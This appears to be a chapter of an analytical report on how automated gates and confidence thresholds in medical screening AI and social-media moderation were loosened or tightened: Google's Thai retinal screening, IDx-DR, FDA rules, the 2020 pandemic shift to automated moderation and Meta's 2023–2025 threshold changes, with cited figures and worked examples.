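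The share of patients affected could have been higher than the share of images rejected, because each patient has two eyes. If the system rejected 20% of images at random and each patient needed a usable picture of both eyes, 36% of patients would have had at least one picture rejected (1 − 0.8²). But poor light tends to spoil both pictures, so the real share of patients was probably closer to the share of images.

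At first, patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some had no car or would lose a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a picture and thought the trip unnecessary. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photograph so that it would pass the quality check. The check is supposed to prompt retakes, but editing is riskier. An edited picture may pass without containing any more information about the eye, and it may no longer resemble the images on which Google tested the system.

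Google responded by changing the study's rules. According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, and the clinics stopped referring these patients automatically. This spared some of them a needless trip.

### Why a working gate creates pressure to loosen it

A refusal causes immediate problems that the nurse and patient both see, but nobody sees a wrong result that it prevents. A clinic that judged the quality check by its staff's experience would therefore tend to think it too strict, even if it was set correctly. The screening target and the queue of patients, some of whom had been waiting since 6 a.m., added to this tendency. Editing a picture fits Rasmussen's "effort gradient" because it is a small shortcut that helps a nurse get through the day.

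The complaints don't show that the standard was right, either. Blurs and dark areas can hide signs of disease, but a specialist may still be able to judge such an image, in which case rejecting it delays care for no benefit. To test the standard, researchers would have to give the rejected images to specialists and count how many they could grade and how many showed disease.

The remedies proposed at the time carry different risks. Google's change left the software's standard alone and made a refusal less burdensome for patients, but it still relied on eye specialists, who were scarce in Thailand. MIT Technology Review reported that Google was also considering training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases. That would be quick for patients, but someone would first need to test how well nurses judge those images. Google could also adapt the model to handle imperfect images,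 which would widen the system's tested conditions if Google repeated the accuracy tests on such images.

The system did well in a larger study at nine Thai primary care sites, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, while specialists reading the same images caught 84.8%, with almost the same specificity (95.4% and 95.5%). This is good evidence for using the system where specialists are scarce. But a specialist checked every image during the study as a safety measure, so the study tested the system under closer supervision than a short-staffed screening program could provide. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor vision and ungradable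 images, so it doesn't show how many patients were referred because of the quality check alone.

Having people check only some of the software's results is a cheaper form of supervision. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, an evaluation of 20,258 screenings in England found that software could cost-effectively replace the first human grader. People would still assess every image the software marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it marked clear. If the software missed 50 cases in a year, reviewers would see only about five. That may be enough to show that its accuracy is slipping, but most of the 50 patients would still be missed.

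### The image check in IDx-DR

IDx-DR, an eye-screening system that the FDA authorized in 2018, also rejects poor images. It was the first device authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. It reports "insufficient quality" if the images are too poor, and otherwise directs staff either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

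The refusal is more important here than in the stroke programs because no radiologist reads the image afterwards. A false negative could leave a patient untreated for a year.

IDx-DR seems to have refused far fewer patients in testing than Google's system did in Thailand. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics and obtained usable images from about 96% of participants. But the trial's staff had followed a standard training protocol, and the figure counts participants, whereas the Thai one counts images. The comparison is more informative about the conditions in which staff took the pictures than about the quality of the software. A US clinic with a dark room and time for retakes might match the trial, while a crowded one might have rejection rates like Thailand's.

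Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the FDA's record, shows that the device's label also limits that version to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. An image-quality check can't detect whether a doctor has already diagnosed the patient, so the clinic has to enforce that limit.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, told MIT Technology Review that AI has to fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty instead of simply rejecting it. That is a fair criticism of sending every rejected patient to another clinic, but it also applies to IDx-DR when a clinic has nobody who can discuss a rejected image.

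### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A maker that wants to accept poorer images or add another camera is changing a device the FDA has already reviewed, and it ordinarily needs a new review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has offered another route, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits three things with its application:

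- a description of the changes it expects to make
- a protocol stating what data it will use, how it will test each change and what result counts as a pass
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can introduce a listed change without another application if it follows the protocol and the change passes. For example, a maker could plan to add a second eye camera if the software caught at least 87% of cases in that camera's pictures. The FDA expects these changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could not turn a stroke-triage program into a diagnostic one.

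Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, used such a plan before the law existed. The software shows a nurse or other user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart, and it assesses the picture's quality as they go. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA highlighted the maker's use of a change control plan for future modifications.

This approach gives a maker a lawful way to respond when users complain that a gate is too strict, and it requires evidence before the maker changes the gate. Its weakness is that the FDA reviews the test method in advance but not each result before the update goes out. The protection therefore depends on whether the maker's test images resemble those from ordinary clinics.

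### The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support

Some medical software needs no FDA review at all. Under a 2016 law, a program that helps health professionals make decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision or offers recommendations.
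4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

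The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA had treated this as too close to directing the doctor. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the guidance does not explain how to judge that only one option is appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA has kept its overall approach, and the agency's own examples support that view:

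| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

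Stroke-triage programs remain devices because they analyze images and support urgent decisions. Software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient is also a device, even if it uses the radiologist's reported findings and other patient information instead of analyzing the image itself. The FDA also lists software that analyzes patient information to detect sepsis and raises an alarm. That description appears to cover alerts like Epic's, although the guidance is not binding and doesn't name products.

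The FDA has a sound reason for keeping urgent uses under its device rules, because a doctor with no time to check a recommendation will probably rely on it. But the fourth condition concerns how the maker designed and described the software, while the time doctors have depends on the hospital. If a hospital doubles its doctors' caseload, they may stop checking recommendations that the maker expected them to have time to review. The software would still be outside the device rules, even though doctors no longer provided the supervision that justified excluding it.

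### General chatbots in clinical use

Many doctors also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which no regulator has cleared for any clinical task. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends for it, so a chatbot sold for general use has no label listing suitable patients or tested clinical uses. The only limits that come with it are in the maker's usage policy.

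Blease and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 family doctors in the United Kingdom for *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*. A fifth had used generative AI tools in clinical practice, and 28% of those users had asked the tools for possible diagnoses. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and their use has probably grown.

Good results from a chatbot alone don't show that doctors will do better with one. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently made little use of its abilities. However, written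 cases leave out the work of examining a patient and deciding which facts matter.

Members of the public had a similar problem in a study described in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy when researchers tested them alone, but did much worse when volunteers asked the questions. The study is weak evidence about doctors, who know better what to ask and can recognize a bad answer. But it does show that a chatbot's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how well a person will do with it.

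The best case for wider use comes from a study that tested the chatbot model and the doctors together. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, although their patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI took part in the study and had an interest in the result.

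In clinics where a second opinion is hard to get, a reduction in errors of that size would be a substantial benefit, and waiting for a formally cleared product would mean more errors in the meantime. But Penda had built the model into its record system, chosen when it would interrupt, and left the decision to the clinician. The result supports using the model in that way, and offers much less support for a doctor pasting a patient's notes into a chatbot and asking what to do.

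## Platforms that replaced moderators with software in March 2020

Before the pandemic, much of the moderation on the largest social media platforms resembled stroke triage, in which software flags a scan and a radiologist then reads it. Software flagged posts that might break the rules, and people decided many of the cases. In March 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent moderators home and let software make more of those decisions alone. They warned users to expect mistakes, and YouTube later published figures that partly measure how many there were.

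### Flags meant for a human reviewer

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes how machine learning normally detects videos that may be harmful and sends them to reviewers, whose decisions also help train the software. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of the videos the software flags.

Those false flags are partly intentional. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* explains that the company configures these systems "deliberately to identify content that may violate our policies". That makes sense if a person will check each flag, but it makes much less sense if the software deletes the video itself.

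Facebook already let software remove some posts without human review, but it still relied on many moderators. It told a UK parliamentary committee that about half of its 35,000 safety and security staff reviewed content. Paul Barrett, who studied the work at New York University, told Scripps News that 15,000 moderators handled 3 million flagged posts a day. Each moderator therefore handled 200 posts a day, with less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, so human review was hurried even before the pandemic.

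Facebook often cited its "proactive rate" as evidence that its software worked well. This rate is the share of removed posts that the software found before any user reported them, and for terrorism it was 98% or 99%. It leaves out harmful posts that nobody found and counts wrongly removed posts as successes, so it could not show whether the software was accurate enough to work alone.

### What changed, and why moderators could not simply work from home

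On March 16, YouTube announced that its automated systems would "start removing some content without human review". The same day, Twitter (2020) said it was using automation for more of its actions against abusive and manipulative posts. During that week, Facebook sent home the contractors who reviewed posts and advertisements. With less human review, all three companies were operating outside their tested conditions, even where the software had not changed.

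On a March 18 press call (transcript in Facebook, 2020), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why reviewers could not simply work from home. Most worked for other firms, with which Facebook had to negotiate new arrangements. Reviewing posts about suicide or child abuse for long periods is distressing, and Facebook relied on having reviewers in offices to provide counselling and make sure they took breaks. Some posts also contained private information that a contractor's family or housemates might see. Google said it kept some staff on site for a similar reason, because their jobs required access to its most sensitive content and account data.

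All three companies said in advance that errors would rise. YouTube expected to remove some videos that broke no rules and to take longer over appeals. Twitter said its systems could "lack the context that our teams bring". Facebook told advertising agencies that it "will inevitably make mistakes", according to McAteer's *'We will inevitably make mistakes'*. Zuckerberg also said that the software's training would degrade over the long term with fewer people involved.

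### YouTube removed more, and more of its removals were wrong

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives YouTube's totals for the last quarter before the full effect of the change and the first quarter after it:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
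| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals nearly doubled partly because the starting point was low. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the same quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*, so the year-on-year rise was only 27%.

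The rise reflects both the loss of reviewers and YouTube's decision to accept lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety in order to catch more harmful videos. Removals in those areas more than tripled, and the removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

The success rate of appeals is better evidence that accuracy fell, because it doubled while people appealed about the same share of removals. But uploaders choose which removals to contest, as patients do with nH Predict, so half of appeals succeeding does not mean that half of removals were wrong. The 1.4% figure isn't the error rate either, because it counts as correct every removal that nobody successfully appealed. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that uploaders have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements fall in the quarter after the removal, which makes both percentages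 slightly inexact.

The true error rate was probably well above 1.4%. Reviewers normally clear "millions" of flagged videos each quarter. If that means only two million, and YouTube removed just a tenth of them without review, it would have taken down 200,000 videos that broke no rules, more than it reinstated.

YouTube could have measured the error rate by having people review a random sample of the videos its software had removed. A sample of 1,000 would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. At the pace Barrett described for Facebook posts, one reviewer could check that many in a week, although videos may take longer.

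### Facebook acted on less self-harm content

Facebook's report for the same quarter shows a different problem. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* sets out how many posts the company acted on, including on Instagram, which it owns:

| Category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
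| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | −52% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, attributed the falls in the first three rows to the shortage of reviewers. He explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) that people review this content and also help improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. If no reviewer sees the original, the software may have nothing to match the copies against, so one missed review can prevent many automatic removals.

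Self-harm posts are also hard for software to judge. Gerrard (2020), in *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*, notes that people often discuss depression through jokes on anonymous meme accounts and that users change the spelling of banned hashtags to get around restrictions. A classifier trained on older posts may therefore miss newer wording. Moderators also have to decide whether a picture of healed scars breaks the rules.

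The figures do not show how much harmful content Facebook missed. The number of self-harm posts it acted on had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and most of that quarter came before reviewers went home. A fall can also mean that people posted less. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company later revised some of its 2020 counts, including those for self-harm.

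Platforms usually measure users' exposure to harmful content by estimating prevalence, the share of content views that involve a violation, from a random sample of views. Facebook stopped this sampling in the spring of 2020 to save reviewers' time. The decision is easier to defend than YouTube's lack of an error rate, because violations in the most serious categories are rare. If they made up 0.05% of views, reviewers would have to check 10,000 views to find about five. But without the sampling, Facebook could not tell how much more harm its users were seeing.

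### Why the errors went in different directions

When a platform has too few reviewers, it has to decide what to do with flagged posts that nobody can check. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts, 600 of which break the rules, and reviewers can check only 300, chosen at random. Removing the other 700 would wrongly take down about 280 posts that follow the rules, while leaving them up would keep about 420 harmful posts online. The platform can make fewer wrongful removals by letting software remove only posts with very high scores, but more harmful posts then stay online.

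YouTube said publicly that it could either limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle or "cast a wider net" and remove some videos that broke no rules. It chose the wider net. Facebook's enforcement weakened mainly in categories where its software depended on people to identify harmful posts first, which would have made YouTube's approach harder to use there.

The contrast between the companies is only partial, because Facebook probably removed too much in other categories. It restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorism, about 6% of all such removals, up from 3% in the previous quarter. Its hate speech removals rose partly because it had improved its software in English and expanded it in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Without appeals or an error rate, outsiders cannot tell how many of the extra removals were correct.

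Appeals almost disappeared. Facebook let people record their disagreement with a decision but told them it probably would not review it again. EFF, a digital rights group, found that Instagram restored about 16,200 posts in the child nudity and exploitation category after appeals in the first quarter of 2020, but only 10 in the second. If Instagram had wrongly removed posts at the same rate in both quarters, nearly 8,000 innocent posts would have stayed down in the second. A platform that stops hearing appeals restores fewer posts, so it can appear to make fewer mistakes. European law has since required large platforms to have staff supervise appeals.

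The pandemic also changed what people posted, so software had to handle unfamiliar posts just as the companies reduced human checks on it. Facebook banned mask sales to stop profiteering, and Barrett described how its software then removed posts by volunteers sewing masks for emergency workers. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* adds that automated moderation works less well in less widely spoken languages, which have less training data.

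In mid-March, Facebook blocked links to legitimate news articles as spam, but this incident does not belong with these errors. Some users blamed the switch to automation. Zuckerberg said a technical fault in a separate spam system was the cause, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators*.

### An emergency, with few prepared alternatives

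The companies acted because of a public health emergency, and there is little sign that competition or a wish to save money drove the decision. Facebook promised to keep paying its contractors in full even if they could not work, and Google promised to pay outsourced staff for the hours they lost, so neither company saved much on wages at first.

The change also differed from the drift that Rasmussen and Vaughan described, because senior managers made it quickly in one large step, announced it and publicly predicted the errors.

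Commercial decisions made before the pandemic narrowed the options. Facebook moved its most sensitive reviewing from contractors to its own full-time employees, who also worked from home. People could therefore review at least some of this material at home when Facebook employed them directly and could supervise their conditions. Even so, Rosen told reporters that graphic content is "very hard for people to moderate" at home with others around, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook removed 7 million posts in Q2 for false coronavirus information* (2020). Facebook also had good reason to worry about contractors' health, because in May 2020 it agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators over mental health problems caused by the job.

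Advertisers gave platforms a reason to remove too much rather than too little. A brand can withdraw its money if its advertisement appears beside an extremist video, while an uploader whose video is removed has much less power. But the advertising boycott of Facebook, which some brands extended to YouTube, began in July, so it cannot explain the platforms' choice in March.

The companies' best defence is that every option in March was bad. Keeping crowded offices open would have endangered moderators, and leaving flagged posts online would have exposed users to more abuse and false medical advice. Software could also act quickly. About 42% of the videos YouTube removed that quarter had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Removing a video that might endanger a child before checking it is reasonable. Wrongly removing suspected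 extremist videos can do more harm than it appears to, because, as EFF notes, software has trouble distinguishing terrorist propaganda from recordings that document war crimes.

YouTube also had a milder option than deletion. It said it might keep some unreviewed videos out of search results, its home page and recommendations, which limits their audience but leaves them online. This would be a poor response to child abuse, but it suits a video that may or may not break the rules. YouTube's later account of its decision leaves out this option and mentions only removing more or removing less.

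The defence also weakens with time. Zuckerberg said on a second call, published by Facebook (2020), that most of the company's contract reviewers were able to work from home by May 12. Arranging this had taken about two months. Many Facebook employees had been working remotely since January because of the outbreak in East Asia, so the company had some warning that offices might close elsewhere. Few organizations planned well for the pandemic, but a company that depends on thousands of outsourced reviewers can reasonably be expected to have a plan for losing access to their offices.

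### Limiting what an unreviewed decision can do

YouTube and Twitter could not quickly make their software as accurate as human reviewers, so they tried to limit the harm from its mistakes. YouTube normally gives a channel a "strike" for breaking the rules and can remove a channel after repeated strikes. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube withheld the strike unless it had high confidence that the video broke a rule. Twitter said it would not permanently suspend any account based solely on automated enforcement. These policies made users who had broken no rules less likely to lose accounts they had spent years building, though they could still lose individual posts.

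This limit is useful in a staffing crisis because it needs no extra reviewers. But some people who had broken the rules escaped a penalty, and YouTube itself decided what counted as high confidence. The limit may also have made errors harder to count, since an uploader who faces no strike has less reason to appeal.

By contrast, Zuckerberg said in May that Facebook was relying more on automated systems to disable accounts as well as to remove posts. Facebook was hearing few appeals at the time, so a user whose account was wrongly disabled had less chance of getting a person to review the case.

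YouTube had warned in March that appeals would be slow, but it assigned extra resources to them. Uploaders filed 325,000 appeals, so reviewers had to check fewer than 3% of the removed videos. Appeals are thus an efficient way to direct scarce reviewers to likely mistakes, but they help only uploaders who notice the removal and think it worth contesting. Facebook prioritized first reviews of the most serious reports over second reviews of other decisions. This protected people at immediate risk but disadvantaged users whose posts it had wrongly removed.

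Facebook also kept people reviewing the most dangerous material. It assigned more staff to suicide and self-injury because Zuckerberg feared that isolation would worsen users' mental health. Even so, it acted on fewer self-harm posts than before. Rosen said the company still dealt with the most harmful posts in these categories, but it published no figures that outsiders could use to check this.

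In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. In the article, which Low (2020) reposted as *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*, he said that software is good at finding videos that might be harmful but often less good at deciding which to remove, and that people make more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. He did not say how many reviewers had returned.

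YouTube restored human review without an order from a regulator. The company had kept its appeals process running, so it could see that half of the contested removals were wrong. Facebook was also bringing reviewers back, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) describes some measures returning to pre-pandemic levels. But Facebook had almost no appeals for the months when it relied most on software, so it could learn little from them about how often the software had been wrong.

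## Meta's changing thresholds for automatic removal

Platforms relied more on software in 2020 because they had lost their reviewers. A company can also give software more power without losing any reviewers, by lowering the threshold score at which the software acts on a post automatically. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, did this across part of the Middle East in October 2023 and lowered the threshold furthest for Palestinians. In January 2025, Meta decided to raise its thresholds.

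### What a threshold assumes

Meta treats a moderation classifier's score as the chance that a comment breaks a rule. This works only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80 of every 100 comments with a score of 80% break the rule. Developers check this by comparing the scores with human labels for a sample of comments.

The result holds for the language, period and range of scores that the sample covered. A platform that has tested its classifier only on comments scoring above 80% has little evidence about comments scoring 30%. Lowering the threshold to 30% takes the classifier outside its tested conditions, even if the software and the language stay the same.

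Dialects cause a similar problem. Everyday Arabic words and spellings vary by country, so a classifier trained mostly on other dialects may mistake an ordinary Palestinian phrase for a threat or miss a real threat. A good average result for Arabic can hide these errors if few of the test comments are Palestinian.

A threshold also implies a judgment about harm. Suppose the scores are calibrated and a comment scores exactly 80%. Hiding it has a 20% chance of silencing someone who broke no rule, and leaving it up has an 80% chance of leaving abuse online. These risks balance if wrongly hiding a comment does four times as much harm as missing an abusive one. For them to balance at 25%, missing an abusive comment must do three times as much harm as wrongly hiding one. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% therefore gives missed abuse 12 times as much weight as before, relative to wrongful hiding.

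### What BSR found about Arabic and Hebrew

Meta had reason to doubt its Arabic scores before the war in Gaza. After fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent study of Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta commissioned the study from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

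BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software flagged more possible violations in Arabic, while more rule-breaking Hebrew posts stayed up. BSR also judged the Arabic classifiers "likely less accurate" for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the classifiers had learned from the decisions of reviewers who did not always understand it.

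BSR published no error rates and inferred its conclusion about the dialect from how Meta built the classifiers. Meta's rules also contributed to the problem. They banned praise of groups that the United States lists as terrorist organizations, including Hamas, which governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break the rules when they discussed their own politics. BSR found no sign that Meta intended to treat Palestinians worse, but concluded that Meta's policies and practices had that effect.

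In September 2023, a month before the war, Meta (2023) reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier. It had also studied whether to build an Arabic classifier for specific dialects and decided to add software that recognizes which dialect a post is in. It was still working on sending Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Meta (2025) reported that this system started in November 2024.

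### From 80% to 25%

On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. The number of comments on Instagram from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023), in the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, revealed how Meta responded. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg from Senator Warren's office that December repeats the Journal's figures:

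| Where | Score at which Meta hid a comment |
|---|---|
| Normally | 80% |
| Part of the Middle East, after October 7 | 40% |
| The Palestinian territories, soon afterwards | 25% |

The cut to 40% had the effect Meta wanted in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but hateful comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. Meta then lowered the threshold again, but only there. Muslim employees objected on an internal forum, where one wrote, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment."

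A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to get the same result as elsewhere. A lower threshold makes sense if the aim is to leave the same amount of abuse visible in each place. But if the scores are calibrated, a comment that scores 30% is equally likely to be abusive wherever it comes from. Meta would still hide that comment if a Palestinian in Gaza wrote it and leave it up if an Israeli did.

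An example with invented numbers shows what such a change can do. Suppose 1,000 comments score above 80%, of which 900 break the rules, and another 5,000 score between 25% and 80%, of which 2,000 do:

| | Hidden at 80% | Added by the change | Hidden at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rules | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Comments that follow the rules | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 40% | 48% |

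The software now hides about three times as many abusive comments and 31 times as many innocent ones. It hides three extra innocent comments for every two extra abusive ones, so the change is worthwhile if missing an abusive comment is more than 1.5 times as bad as hiding an innocent one. Believing that it is seems defensible during a war, when threats can lead to violence.

The case for the change is weaker if the classifier handles the dialect badly. Suppose only 1,000 of the 5,000 added comments break the rules. The software then hides a total of 1,900 comments correctly and 4,100 wrongly, and the change is worthwhile only if missing an abusive comment is more than four times as bad as wrongly hiding an acceptable one. Meta therefore needed to know how accurate its scores were in Palestinian Arabic. BSR had questioned their accuracy a year earlier.

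Meta could have found out quickly by having people who knew the dialect check a random sample of a few hundred of the newly hidden comments. It has not published the result of any such check.

### Errors during the war

Meta also lowered the thresholds at which its software removed posts, a more serious step than hiding comments. The Oversight Board reported that the change affected the classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, and applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. In the three days after the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 posts in Hebrew and Arabic, according to JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023).

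The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes one mistaken removal. In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video under the graphic violence rule and rejected the user's appeal, and nobody at Meta reviewed either decision. After the Board took the case, Meta restored the video with a warning screen. The Board also overturned the removal of a video of a woman begging Hamas kidnappers for her life, so the errors also affected people other than Palestinians and their supporters.

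The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the Al-Shifa mistake. But Meta's software rejected the appeal because of "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. If the score was that high, the software might have removed the video under the old threshold too. In that case, the main fault was that no person reviewed the appeal.

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases in which Meta removed or suppressed posts or restricted accounts, nearly all involving peaceful support for Palestinians. In more than 300 cases, the user could not appeal because the appeal function was missing or did not work. The organization had publicly asked people to send in cases, so the total does not measure how often Meta made mistakes or whether they affected one side more than the other.

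Most of these cases probably had nothing to do with the 25% threshold. They came from more than 60 countries and were mainly in English, while the threshold applied only to comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta most often cited its spam rule, which was not among the four classifiers the Board listed. The cases are better evidence of a wider problem with automated enforcement and appeals.

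Meta told Human Rights Watch that temporary measures during a conflict could limit harmless or helpful content by accident. To limit the damage, Meta withheld the usual penalty on a user's account when software removed a video because it matched one that staff had already judged to break the rules, much as YouTube had done in 2020. Meta had called the lower thresholds for posts temporary, but it had not returned them to their earlier levels by December 11, two months after the attack. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional measures, but noted that by November Meta no longer faced the same problem of attackers broadcasting their own violence.

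### The January 2025 reversal

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would use its filters mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For milder violations, it would usually wait for a user to report the post. Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed anything, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

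Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. It was removing millions of posts a day, so hundreds of thousands of those daily removals could have been wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company responded by switching off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raising the thresholds of others, and in some cases requiring more than one review before a removal. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

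A platform that removes fewer posts will also make fewer wrongful removals, even if its judgment does not improve. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If the same share of removals had been wrong in both periods, wrongful removals in that category would have fallen by 54%. Meta had also relaxed its hate speech rules in January, so some posts it would once have removed no longer broke them.

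The share of removals that are correct is a better measure. Meta put this share above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights, a trade news site. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies that 80% to 90% were correct. If Meta calculated the figures the same way, Facebook improved, but Instagram may have improved only a little.

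Meta also said that it had removed less than 0.1% of all posts in error. This figure is consistent with the others, and sounds far better mostly because Meta removes so few posts. For example, if a platform removes 5,000 of every million posts and 13% of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed 650 posts, or 0.065% of the total.

Harmful content became more common in some categories. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, as a share of views, rose to about three times its earlier level:

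| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the rise |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | For a rise in the third quarter, mainly changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes the explanation about labelling, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the latest figures. Because the labelling changed, the table cannot show how much of the increase came from the higher thresholds. In its explanation for early 2025, Meta accepted that the higher thresholds were part of the cause. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in that quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta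 reported little change in most other categories.

### AI in place of contractors

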